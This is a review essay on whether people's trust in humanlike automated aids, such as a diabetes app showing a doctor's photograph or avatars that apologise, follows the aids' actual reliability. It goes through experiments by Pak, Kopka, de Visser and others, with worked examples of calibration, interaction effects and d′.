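# Does trust in humanlike automated aids follow how reliable they are?

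## The question and how experiments test it

An automated aid is a machine that gives advice a person may accept or reject. Examples include navigation systems, programs that mark suspicious spots on an X-ray, and chatbots that answer medical questions. All of them are sometimes wrong. An aid's reliability is the share of its advice that is correct, and anyone deciding how much to rely on the aid would want to know this share, at least roughly.

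Many aids also have humanlike cues, which are features that make a machine seem more like a person, such as a face, a name, a human voice, first-person wording or a warm tone. Designers can often add these cues without changing the advice. Putting a doctor's photograph on a diabetes app, for instance, doesn't change how often the app is right, so any extra trust that follows has nothing to do with reliability. People might also stop paying attention to how good the advice is, but that is a separate effect. An experiment can show that people trust a humanlike aid more without showing that they no longer respond to how often it is right, and the reverse is also possible.

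*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that is still the source of much of the field's vocabulary, opens with accidents in which people trusted automation too much. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. The review also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. The usual terms for these two kinds of failure come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse".

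### Trust, reliance and the match with reliability

Trust, as Lee and See define it, is an attitude: a person expects that some agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. Experimenters usually measure trust by asking for ratings and reliance by counting how often people follow the advice. (Some papers call reliance compliance, dependence or behavioural trust.)

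Trust and reliance often move together, but not always. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine and still leave it off, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The information brought users' confidence closer to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so confidence ratings alone would have made the intervention look successful.

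Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, or following an aid more than its reliability warrants. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, or using an aid less than its reliability warrants. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describe an experiment that put numbers on both. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. Before they answered, an aid displayed "present" or "absent". Depending on the group, the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers took the probability of a student's error when the aid was wrong as their measure of misuse, and the probability of an error when the aid was right as their measure of disuse. The values were 0.27 and 0.13, and the same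 tilt towards misuse appeared at every level of reliability. (The 0.27 will include some errors that students would have made with no aid at all, so it is not a clean count of wrong advice followed.)

The tilt depended on more than the students and the task. In related experiments with the same pictures, students recorded their own answers before seeing the aid's, then chose whether a cash-like reward should depend on their answers or the aid's. Even among students who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

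Lee and See's account of appropriate trust distinguishes calibration from resolution. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the aid's capability. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, a well-calibrated person's trust falls on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Resolution, their term for sensitivity to reliability, is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who puts 75% trust in every aid is perfectly calibrated to an aid that is right 75% of the time, but has no sensitivity. If someone always trusts 20 points too much, their trust is fully sensitive but badly calibrated at every point on the graph.

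Both properties concern a person's stance towards an aid as a whole, whereas discrimination means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. A person could know that an aid is right 75% of the time but not know which of its answers are wrong. Raees and Papangelis treat the ability to tell right advice from wrong, together with acting on it, as the core of appropriate reliance. They excluded several studies from their review because those studies measured only overall accuracy, agreement with the aid or changes of mind. A user who always agrees with a very accurate system will score well on all of these measures without judging any of its advice.

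For trust ratings, a fair standard is that they match the aid's reliability, so people should think that an aid that is right 90% of the time is right that often. The standard for behaviour is less obvious. If users can't tell which answers are wrong, they will be right most often by always following an aid that is more accurate than they are and never following one that isn't. Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people do something close to this. In their account, people compare the aid's perceived reliability with their own, and making an aid more reliable will not increase its use until it seems better than working alone. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust in the literature they reviewed. That matters here because "calibrated reliance" can mean following a 90% reliable aid 90% of the time or following it always.

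### Two accounts of how people treat a machine

A face might matter because people treat computers socially, a view held by Clifford Nass and his colleagues and known as "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review experiments in which people mindlessly applied social rules and expectations, including gender stereotypes, to computers. In perhaps the best-known experiment in this line of research, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on that computer than when they answered on paper or on another computer across the room, as people do when a colleague asks for feedback in person. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied doing this.

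Very slight cues seem to be enough to produce some of these responses. Lee and See cite work by Nass and others in which dominant users liked software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred phrases such as "Perhaps you should do this".

Under the rival account, people hold machines to a different standard from humans and forgive their errors less readily. Dzindolet and colleagues told students that they would get help on 200 of the soldier pictures, either from the automated detector or from a previous participant's decisions, and that the helper was not perfect. Students expected about 14 errors from the machine and about 46 from the person, or roughly 93% accuracy against 77%. Later authors call this expectation the perfect-automation schema. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* states the general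 claim that high expectations make trust fall more steeply after an automation failure than after a human error.

These accounts predict different effects of giving an aid a face. If people apply social rules to computers, they should respond more socially to a more humanlike aid, give it some of the courtesy and benefit of the doubt they give each other, and trust it more. If people expect machines to be perfect and humans to be fallible, the face should make the aid seem more fallible and lower their initial trust. The accounts also disagree about errors. On a strict reading of the social view, a mistake should reduce trust in a machine about as much as it would in a person, because people already treat the machine as a person. On the perfect-automation view, a mistake should reduce trust in the machine more, and a humanlike cue should make that loss smaller.

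The evidence for the perfect-automation view is mixed. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on people's attitudes to automation, earlier researchers split the schema into high expectations and the all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two were weakly correlated, and only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted a loss of trust after errors. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that high expectations cause the loss of trust.

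Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested the comparison directly with a simulated X-ray task. They described the source of the advice as an AI, a human expert or a human novice, and had it work perfectly, then fail, then recover. Participants trusted the expert more than the AI and the AI more than the novice, and they were no less forgiving of the AI than of either human. This suggests that human versus machine is not quite the right contrast, because whether people trust the human more depends on the human's expertise. The human helper in Dzindolet and colleagues' study was a previous participant, in effect a novice, so it is not very surprising that people expected more from a purpose-built detector. The effect of a humanlike cue on trust may likewise depend on which human it calls to mind, such as a doctor or a fellow student.

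Most of these studies compare a machine with a person, but an aid with a face is still a machine, and its users generally know that. Both accounts therefore have to be extended a little to cover humanlike aids, and only experiments that vary the humanlike cue itself can show how far they apply.

### Crossing the cue with reliability

In the standard design, experimenters build a plain version and a humanlike version of an aid, and make each version highly reliable for some participants (or in some blocks of trials) and less reliable for others, which gives four conditions. If they assign participants to conditions at random and keep the wording, timing and difficulty the same, differences between the conditions are due to the humanlike design, the reliability, or their combination.

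The main effect of a humanlike cue is the difference in average reliance between the humanlike aid and the plain one. Many papers report little else, but it does not show whether people respond to reliability. Suppose people follow the plain aid 80% of the time when it is highly reliable and 40% when it is not, for an average of 60%, and follow the humanlike aid 70% of the time on average. The main effect is 10 points. People could reach that 70% average by following the humanlike aid 90% of the time when it is highly reliable and 50% when it is not, or 80% and 60%, or 100% and 40%. The gap between the reliable and unreliable versions is 40 points in the first case, 20 in the second and 60 in the third, compared with 40 for the plain aid.

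The interaction measures whether a humanlike cue changes how strongly trust responds to reliability. It is the gap in trust between high and low reliability for the humanlike aid, minus the same gap for the plain one. In the three cases just given, it is 0, −20 and +20 points. Zero means that the cue left sensitivity to reliability unchanged, a negative value means that it reduced sensitivity, and a positive value means that it increased it. An experiment in which the aid has only one level of reliability cannot measure the interaction, however many people take part. Some experiments let reliability fall during the session instead of varying it between groups. Their results may then be described in terms of trust resilience, which means a smaller fall in trust when an aid makes errors or becomes less reliable. This is the same as a smaller gap, although the term sounds more favourable. Whether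 it is desirable depends on whether the aid's performance justified the loss of trust.

Experiments need the plain version as a baseline because people can be insensitive to reliability even when an aid is not humanlike. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a flight-simulation study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which an automated monitor was right either 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. Operators relied on it too much in both conditions, so long as its reliability stayed constant. Participants also need a fair chance to learn how reliable each aid is. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had students sort shapes with aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. Each aid had its own avatar and appeared in a separate session. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed aids of differing reliability at random from trial to trial, and reliability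 had less influence on performance. If participants respond the same way to aids of differing reliability, they may not care about reliability, or the set-up may only have made it hard to track.

With equal groups, the standard error of the interaction, which is a difference between differences, is twice that of the main effect, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many people. A study that reports a clear main effect and "no significant interaction" may have had too few people to detect one. A ceiling effect can also distort the interaction. If people already follow the reliable plain aid 95% of the time, a cue can add at most 5 percentage points there, but it can raise reliance on the unreliable aid much more. The gap in reliance between the two aids will then shrink even if the cue's underlying effect is the same for both.

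### Three claims as patterns of data

Writers on humanlike aids make three easily confused claims, each of which implies a different line on a graph of reliance against reliability. The first is that humanlike cues raise reliance on bad advice. In its simplest form, this means people follow the humanlike aid more whether it is good or poor, so the whole line is higher. The second is that the cues make people respond less to differences in reliability, which flattens the slope. The third is that the cues improve calibration, either because a more engaging aid keeps people paying attention or because the cue carries useful information, as a hesitant voice might. This would make the slope steeper.

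An invented example shows how each pattern would affect a user's accuracy. One aid is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The user is right 70% of the time, both when working alone and when setting the advice aside. The user also cannot tell whether a particular piece of advice is right, so they are equally likely to follow good and bad advice. With the plain versions, the user follows the better aid 80% of the time and the poorer one 40%. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% with the better aid and 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 70% = 66% with the poorer one, for an average of 76%. The table compares the three possible effects of a humanlike cue with this baseline and counts mistakes over 1,000 pieces of advice from each aid.

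| Invented pattern | Reliance on the 90% aid | Reliance on the 60% aid | Gap | Average accuracy | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain aids | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 76% | 240 | 540 |
| Higher level | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 76.5% | 290 | 390 |
| Flatter slope | 85% | 65% | 20 points | 75.25% | 345 | 345 |
| Steeper slope | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 77.5% | 210 | 510 |

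In the higher-level row, the user follows 290 pieces of wrong advice instead of 240, so the cue does increase overreliance. But the user is also right more often than before, because underreliance on the better aid had been reducing accuracy more than overreliance on the poorer one. Following the better aid instead of one's own judgement gains 20 points of accuracy each time, while following the poorer aid loses 10, and the cue increased both kinds of following equally.

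This result depends on how accurate the user is without the aid, so it is not a reason for comfort. If the same person were 80% accurate alone, the gain and the loss would swap sizes, and the same shift in reliance would lower average accuracy from 80% to 79.5%. Zhang and colleagues cite a threshold of about 70–75% reliability, below which an aid may leave people worse off than no aid. In the example, the threshold is the user's unaided accuracy. We can therefore infer little about harm from a finding that a cue "increases reliance" unless we know how good the aid was and how good its users were without it.

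The flatter slope does worse than the plain aids even though it raises reliance on the more reliable aid, because most of the added reliance is on the less reliable one. The steeper slope does best, but its average reliance is 60%, the same as for the plain aids. An experimenter who tested only for a main effect of the cue would find none in that case and might well conclude that the face made no difference.

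None of the rows comes near the best available result, which is an average of 80%. A user would get it by always following the 90% aid and never following the 60% aid, even if they couldn't tell whether any particular piece of advice was right.

### Telling right advice from wrong

Real users can often judge some of the advice they get, because they already know part of the answer, the advice looks odd, or a voice sounds unsure. Measuring this ability means comparing how often people accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice. Someone who accepts nearly everything will score high on both, so neither figure alone shows whether they can tell the two apart.

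Researchers often borrow a measure from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. It is written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A share of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether they accept 20% of it or 90%. A larger d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong.

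A second invented example compares two versions of a single aid, so its percentages are shares of right and wrong advice accepted, rather than reliance on two different aids. Users of the plain version accept 90% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. Users of a humanlike version accept 95% and 45%. The two groups discriminate between right and wrong advice almost equally well, since d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.81 from unrounded z values, for the plain version and 1.64 − (−0.13), or about 1.77, for the humanlike one. But users of the humanlike version are more willing to accept advice of either kind. The average of the two z values, a rough index of that willingness, doubles from 0.38 to 0.76. The raw percentages make their judgement look much worse, because they accept half again as much wrong advice and the gap between the two shares shrinks from 60 points to 50.

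The extra bad advice does harm either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If users have become more willing to accept advice in general, making them more cautious could reverse the change. If they had lost the ability to tell good advice from bad, caution would lead them to accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice, and they would need better information about each piece of advice.

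The measure has its own weaknesses. It assumes that the evidence a person uses follows bell curves of the same width for right and wrong advice. It also becomes infinite when someone accepts all of one kind or none of the other, so researchers have to adjust such rates slightly before computing it. It can also mislead when an experiment contains more than one aid. The user in the table who followed two plain aids 80% and 40% of the time had, by assumption, no ability to judge individual pieces of advice. When the two aids are pooled, however, that user has accepted 64% of all right advice and 48% of all wrong advice, for a d′ of about 0.41. That score comes entirely from knowing which aid is better, and d′ is zero when calculated for each aid separately.

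## A doctor's photograph on a diabetes advice app

In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012) asked 45 students and 45 people aged 64 to 83, none of whom had type 2 diabetes, to imagine that they had recently been diagnosed with it. Each person answered 30 questions about managing the disease, each with four possible answers and a scenario that contained the necessary information. A third of each age group worked alone. The others had a mock smartphone app that suggested an answer and showed either an image of gears or a picture of a smiling female doctor in her mid-twenties. Both versions made the same suggestions.

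The app was right on 20 of the 30 questions, or 67%. The researchers told participants only that it was not always reliable, so people had to judge its reliability from the feedback after each question. To let trust build up, the researchers had the app answer the three practice questions and the first seven real ones correctly. It made its first mistake on question 8, and from that question on it was right on 13 of 23, or 57%.

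Participants could agree with a suggestion, disagree with it, or "peek". Agreeing ended the question, while disagreeing opened a list of all four answers to choose from. Peeking showed the four answers before the participant decided whether to agree, but it took 30 seconds, to mimic the time it takes to check with a friend or a doctor. The delay mattered because younger participants had two minutes per question and older ones four, and a quick correct answer added more to an on-screen "health" score than a slow one.

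The researchers turned these choices into a reliance score, which they call behavioural trust. Disagreeing at once scored 1, peeking and then disagreeing 2, peeking and then agreeing 3, and agreeing at once 4. The score mixes how often people took the advice with how often they checked it first, so a higher average could come from either. Participants also rated their trust in the app from 1 to 7 after every question, before learning whether their answer was right.

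| Group | Rated trust (1–7) | Reliance score (1–4) | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no aid | – | – | 49% | 40 |
| Younger, gears | 4.46 | 2.98 | 62% | 43 |
| Younger, doctor | 5.40 | 3.29 | 65% | 27 |
| Older, no aid | – | – | 54% | 89 |
| Older, gears | 5.20 | 3.09 | 63% | 78 |
| Older, doctor | 5.12 | 3.34 | 66% | 76 |

Younger adults rated their trust in the doctor version almost a point higher than in the gears version, while older adults' ratings hardly differed. Reliance rose by a similar amount with the doctor in both age groups, so older adults relied more on that version without reporting much more trust in it. Across participants, the correlation between rated trust and the reliance score was only 0.35.

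People were more accurate with either version of the app than when working alone, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. Pak and colleagues also say that people were faster with the doctor than with the gears. Younger adults' times seem to support this, but the researchers' own comparison found a significant difference only between the doctor and no aid.

Each row of the table covers only 15 people. The 95% confidence interval for the younger adults' gain in trust, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the photograph's effect on them could have been slight or very large.

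Some of the printed effect sizes are also wrong. Partial eta squared is the variation due to an effect as a share of that variation plus the unexplained variation. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a statistics primer, gives a formula for calculating it from an F value. For the effect of the picture on reliance, F(1,52) = 11.06, so partial eta squared is 11.06 / (11.06 + 52), or about 0.18. Pak and colleagues print 0.90, which would mean that the picture left almost no variation unexplained. For the finding that the picture affected the two age groups' trust differently, they print 0.60 where the formula gives 0.09. Other effect sizes in the paper fit the formula. Those that don't are close to the "observed power" of each test, a different statistic that software often lists in the same output, so this may be a copying error. The F values still support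 an effect on reliance, but 0.90 greatly overstates its size.

### Was the extra reliance a mistake?

The accuracy figures suggest that, on average, the photograph did not cause overtrust, even though it led people to rely more on an app that was wrong a third of the time. Anyone who agreed with every suggestion would have scored 67%, slightly better than any group managed. Without an aid, younger adults scored 49% and older adults 54%. Unless participants could tell the app's good suggestions from its bad ones, those who saw the gears relied on it too little, and the doctor's photograph moved reliance in the right direction.

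Participants could have beaten the 67% they would get by accepting every suggestion, but no group did so on average. The scenarios contained the information needed to answer, and people working alone scored about twice what they would have by guessing among four answers, so they clearly worked some of it out. Someone who used that ability to catch even a few of the ten wrong suggestions, while accepting the right ones, would have scored above 67%.

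Even if relying more on the app improved the younger adults' accuracy, the expected gain was so small that the experiment had almost no chance of detecting it. If nobody peeked, their scores of 2.98 and 3.29 would mean that they agreed with 66% of the app's suggestions when it showed the gears and 76% when it showed the doctor. If they also agreed at random, and were right 49% of the time when they set a suggestion aside, their accuracy would rise from about 61% to 62.5%. The actual figures were 62% and 65%, and with groups this small the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way.

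Pak and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with the 20 right suggestions and how often with the 10 wrong ones, and that split is needed to settle the question. Ten extra percentage points of agreement is three extra agreements per person. If people agree at random, two of those will fall on right suggestions and one on a wrong suggestion, and accuracy will rise slightly. If all three fall on wrong suggestions that the person would otherwise have corrected, accuracy will drop by 10 points. No such drop occurred, and both age groups got about one more question right with the doctor than with the gears. A result between these two cases remains possible, though, and without the split nobody can calculate d′ or say whether the photograph affected how well people told good advice from bad.

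The order of the errors matters because over the last 23 questions the app was right only 57% of the time, not much more than the 54% that older adults managed alone over the whole test. The case for always agreeing is much weaker there, and a user tracking the app's performance would have started to rely on it less. The doctor group may have been slower or quicker to do so than the gears group, but the published averages cover all 30 questions and can't show either. The experiment also tested only one level of reliability, so it bears on just the first of the three claims about humanlike cues, that they raise reliance on bad advice, and it doesn't settle that claim.

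Pak and colleagues compared each trust rating with the participant's confidence in their own answer. Participants agreed with the app on 80% of trials when their trust in it was higher than their confidence, and on 34% when it was lower. This resembles the proposal by Dzindolet and colleagues that people weigh an aid against themselves. However, participants gave both ratings after choosing. Someone who has just overruled the app will naturally report less trust in it than in their own answer, so the decision may have shaped the ratings.

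### A face or a medical expert

The smiling doctor differs from the set of gears both in being human and in looking like a medical expert. The human's expertise mattered a lot in Rieger and colleagues' X-ray study, so the doctor's apparent expertise could account for much of the effect here. Pak and colleagues chose two extreme images to give themselves the best chance of detecting any effect. A smiling face with no medical connection would have helped to separate the effect of looking human from that of looking like an expert.

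They also consider whether participants agreed with the friendly face because they guessed that the experimenter wanted them to. They argue that each person saw only one version of the app, so any such pressure should have been equally strong with the gears. This doesn't fully rule out the problem, because the photograph itself could have given people the hint.

Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, ran a similar comparison with 494 US residents, a sample sized to detect the average effect in a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues. Participants read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes and decided whether he needed professional care or could treat himself. A mock symptom checker then contradicted each person's answer on a screen that showed a male doctor, an icon representing AI or a company logo. With the doctor,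 79.4% changed their answer to match the app, compared with 77.5% with the logo and 76.4% with the AI icon. Rated trust was 4.5 out of 7 in all three groups. Almost everyone (97%) could recall which image they had seen, so they had not overlooked it.

This is good evidence that a doctor's picture does little to raise rated trust in that setting. The margin of error on the ratings is about 0.2 points, far less than the gain of nearly a point among Pak and colleagues' younger adults, although the two studies used different questionnaires. The evidence on behaviour is weaker. The difference of 1.9 percentage points between doctor and logo has a 95% interval from roughly −7 to +11, so the picture could still increase agreement by as much as the 2012 scores suggest.

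Kopka and colleagues think the picture may matter only when users can judge an app's accuracy. Their participants saw one piece of advice and never learned whether it was right, whereas the diabetes participants got feedback 30 times. That could explain the different results, but the studies also differ in the task, the doctor's gender and the image in the comparison group. Kopka's participants were also very willing to follow the symptom checker, whatever was on the screen. Of the 34 who said they were 100% certain of their first answer, 19 changed it.

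### Changing the doctor's age and gender

Pak and colleagues suspected that their doctor had no effect on older adults' trust ratings because she was young. People may trust an adviser who resembles them, and she was in her twenties. Pak, McLaughlin and Bass followed this up in *A multi-level analysis of the effects of age and gender stereotypes* (2014). Pak reprinted that paper in *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance* (2015), his final report to the US Air Force, which funded the study.

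Sixty students and 47 older adults read 24 diabetes scenarios. Each scenario came with a picture of an app, its advice, and a statement that the app had been right 45%, 70% or 95% of the time. The app showed a younger woman, a younger man, an older woman or an older man as the adviser, and every participant saw each combination of adviser and reliability twice. After each scenario, participants rated how much they trusted the app, from 1 to 7, and how likely they would be to follow its advice.

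Stated reliability had the largest effect, but the adviser's apparent gender also mattered at some levels. Among the younger advisers, participants trusted the woman less than the man when the app was 45% reliable, and there was no significant gender difference at 70% or 95%. Among the older advisers, they trusted the woman less at 70% only. The coefficients that the researchers publish imply roughly these average ratings:

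| Pictured adviser | Trust at 45% | Trust at 95% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger woman | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Younger man | 4.2 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Older woman | 3.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Older man | 4.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

These figures come from a model in which trust rises in equal steps, so they smooth out the dip for the older woman at 70%. Trust in the younger woman's app responded much more strongly to reliability than trust in the younger man's. So changing a humanlike cue can change how strongly trust responds to reliability, as well as how high trust is. But every app in the study pictured a human adviser, with no nonhuman image such as gears for comparison, so the results can't show whether a human picture makes people more or less sensitive to reliability.

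The researchers recommend the younger man for designers who need users to keep trusting an imperfect system, because trust in him fluctuates less. This is odd advice if the goal is for trust to match reliability. Users should trust an app that is right 45% of the time far less than one that is right 95% of the time, and the recommended face makes them respond least to that difference. But a seven-point scale has no agreed conversion into percentages, so these data can't show whether a rise of 1.3 or of 2.2 points is closer to what the difference in reliability justified.

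They explain the gender differences by suggesting that people fall back on stereotypes when reliability is ambiguous, but they aren't consistent about what counts as ambiguous. In the introduction, they predict that stereotypes will have no effect when an aid is clearly reliable or clearly unreliable. In the results section, they treat 45% reliability as ambiguous, which makes the finding for younger advisers fit the prediction, but in the discussion they call the same figure "catastrophically low". The results also didn't support the idea that older people prefer an adviser of their own age. Older participants trusted older and younger advisers about equally at every level of reliability, while the students preferred older advisers at 45%.

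The gender effect was also small. For the younger advisers at 45%, the printed partial eta squared is 0.2, but F(1,1272) = 24.64 implies about 0.02. Later studies that used voices instead of pictures did not find the same pattern. *User Perceptions and Stereotypic Responses to Gender and Age of Voice Assistants* (Watkins, 2021), a master's thesis from Pak's department, again varied age, gender and reliability in health scenarios. At low reliability, participants trusted the young female voice most. In *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* (Goodman, 2024), 150 younger and older adults heard medical advice from four voices. They trusted the younger man's voice more than the younger woman's or the older man's, but the effects were small and showed no consistent bias by age or gender. Voices and photographs may call up different stereotypes, but with results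 this inconsistent, it would be unwise to choose an adviser's face based on the 2014 findings.

### What rated scenarios can show about reliance

Rated scenarios let researchers show each person many combinations of face and reliability, and tell everyone exactly how reliable each app is supposed to be. The 2014 study can therefore show how people's stated trust changes with the reliability shown on screen, and whether that change depends on whose face is next to it. It can't show whether people would have worked out an app's reliability from its successes and failures, as participants in the 2012 experiment had to. It also can't show whether they would have caught bad advice, because the advice in all 24 scenarios was correct, even when the app was supposedly wrong more often than right.

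It also did not measure whether participants relied on the advice. Participants' ratings of trust and of their likelihood of following the advice were so closely correlated (0.83) that the researchers analysed only the trust ratings. They acknowledge that trust may not translate into behaviour, but cite earlier work in which the two were strongly correlated. In their own diabetes experiment, however, the correlation between trust ratings and what people did was only 0.35. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but people can easily give consistent ratings when both questions are on the same screen and nothing depends on the answers.

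In more recent experiments with language models, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people's ratings of their advisers mostly corresponded to how much they relied on them. But in one experiment, participants who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant's advice rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still followed it on 61% of the final trials.

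## Declining advice from a computer, an avatar and a person

Pak and colleagues gave every participant an equally reliable diabetes app, so they couldn't compare how people respond to a good adviser and a poor one. The psychologist Ewart de Visser and his colleagues have made that comparison several times using "cognitive agents", advisers that are plain computers, look humanlike or are presented as people. In *The World Is Not Enough* (2012), a five-page conference paper, they reported that more humanness improved people's calibration and their appropriate compliance (following an adviser when it is right and not when it is wrong). The benefit was greatest when the adviser was unreliable.

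That sounds like the steeper slope, in which people respond more strongly to differences in reliability. Four years later, de Visser's group published a seemingly opposite result, that people lost less trust in humanlike agents than in a computer as advice got worse. The two findings are compatible only if people lose too much trust in the computer.

How far trust falls can't show whether resilience, meaning a smaller loss of trust, is good or bad. Suppose an adviser's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, and trust falls from 95% to 25% for a computer and from 90% to 45% for a humanlike agent. The humanlike agent has lost less trust, and people's trust in it is also closer to its 50% accuracy. If trust instead falls from 95% to 50% for the computer and from 95% to 70% for the humanlike agent, the humanlike agent has again lost less trust, but people trust it 20 points too much.

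### Three experiments with worsening advice

In *Almost Human*, De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) wanted to reconcile the view that people treat computers socially with the view that people respond to machines in a distinct way. They proposed that both are right, and that which one applies depends on how humanlike the agent is. They tested this in three experiments on the formation, violation and repair of trust. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (a computer-generated character) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. The agents differed in behaviour as well as appearance.

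Starting with good advice lets people build trust before the errors increase. But everyone then gets the worst advice last, so tiredness or boredom could contribute to a fall in trust along with the errors. That shouldn't bias the comparison between agents, since it applies to all of them. A more serious difficulty is that trust may fall slowly either because people noticed the adviser getting worse and made allowances for it, or because they didn't notice. Trust ratings look the same in both cases, but asking participants how many of the last ten answers were right would help to tell them apart.

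De Visser and colleagues found that trust was more resilient when the agent was more humanlike. The perfect-automation view predicts this result, which is also consistent with the claim that humanlike cues make people respond less to differences in reliability.

Greater uncertainty made the effect larger. One plausible reason is that people have to notice an error before it can lower their trust in an adviser. When they can't be sure that the advice was wrong, they can give the adviser the benefit of the doubt, and they may do so more readily if it resembles a person. They will also rely more on what they believed about the adviser at the start.

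If this carries over to real aids, it is rather worrying, because trust in a humanlike aid would hold up best among users who can't easily tell whether its advice was good, and they most need some other way of noticing that the aid has got worse. A driver learns within minutes that a navigation system has chosen a blocked road, but a patient who follows poor advice about diet may never find out, and neither may an analyst whose forecast concerns events ten years away.

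### Apologies after an error

People who make a mistake often apologise, explain themselves or promise to do better. When de Visser and colleagues built humanlike trust repair of this kind into their agents, the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human largely disappeared. This suggests that a computer that behaves considerately after an error can keep about as much trust as a person does. If so, an adviser's behaviour after an error matters more than its appearance, and a designer could make trust in a plain program more resilient by adding a line of text.

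Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the text tells the user. Esterwood and Robert's *Do You Still Trust Me?* divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Between people, an apology is evidence of benevolence and integrity, but reliability is a matter of ability. Apologising for wrong answers doesn't make an aid give fewer of them, so trust that recovers because of an apology recovers for a reason unrelated to how reliable the advice is. An explanation can help the user judge the advice. If an aid reports that it confuses two similar drugs, its user can check its advice on those drugs and keep relying on the rest.

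Esterwood and Robert crossed high and low humanlikeness with four repair strategies, a design well suited to testing whether an apology works better from a humanlike robot. In another experiment, which the University of Michigan's *Robot* summarises, 240 people dealt with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. Trust was hard to win back after several mistakes, whichever response the robot gave. A single apology may work because people take the error for a lapse, which becomes harder to believe with each new mistake.

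In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared human and robotic partners who let people down either by mistake or by deliberate choice. The distinction matters for apologies because a partner that made a bad choice can promise to choose differently, but an aid that gives wrong advice by mistake can't make itself more accurate by promising to.

### A study of 84 men, with and without oxytocin

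In *A Little Anthropomorphism Goes a Long Way* (2017), de Visser's group again tested the computer, the avatar and the human, each at 100% and 50% reliability. The participants were 84 healthy men. One group inhaled oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, and the other inhaled a placebo. The men then played a number-guessing game with recommendations from the agents, as Lu, one of the researchers, explains in *Oxytocin and Trust in Cognitive Agents*.

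Only the placebo group is relevant to how people ordinarily treat a humanlike aid. These men trusted and followed the agents less as the agents became more humanlike. Pak and colleagues' experiment found the opposite, with a doctor's photograph increasing reliance, but the result fits the perfect-automation view. The kind of person the agent brings to mind may also matter, as it did in Rieger and colleagues' X-ray study. Pak's app showed a doctor next to medical advice, whereas people have no special reason to expect a person to be good at guessing numbers.

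This result is about the overall level of trust. It doesn't show whether the men distinguished less sharply between a 100% reliable agent and a 50% reliable one when the agent was humanlike.

Men given oxytocin treated the computer and the human much as the placebo group did, but they trusted and followed the avatar more than that group and performed better with it. De Visser and colleagues took this as a sign that the hormone increases people's affinity for social cues in a machine. Even if they are right, we can learn little from this result about how a face affects people who have not taken oxytocin.

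The hormone result itself is also open to doubt. Much of the interest in oxytocin and trust comes from a 2005 experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, in which participants decided how much money to hand to a trustee, who would then decide how much to give back. Scientific American reported at the time that 45% of the oxytocin group showed the highest level of trust, compared with 21% of the placebo group. That is 13 of 29 men compared with 6 of 29, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 47 percentage points.

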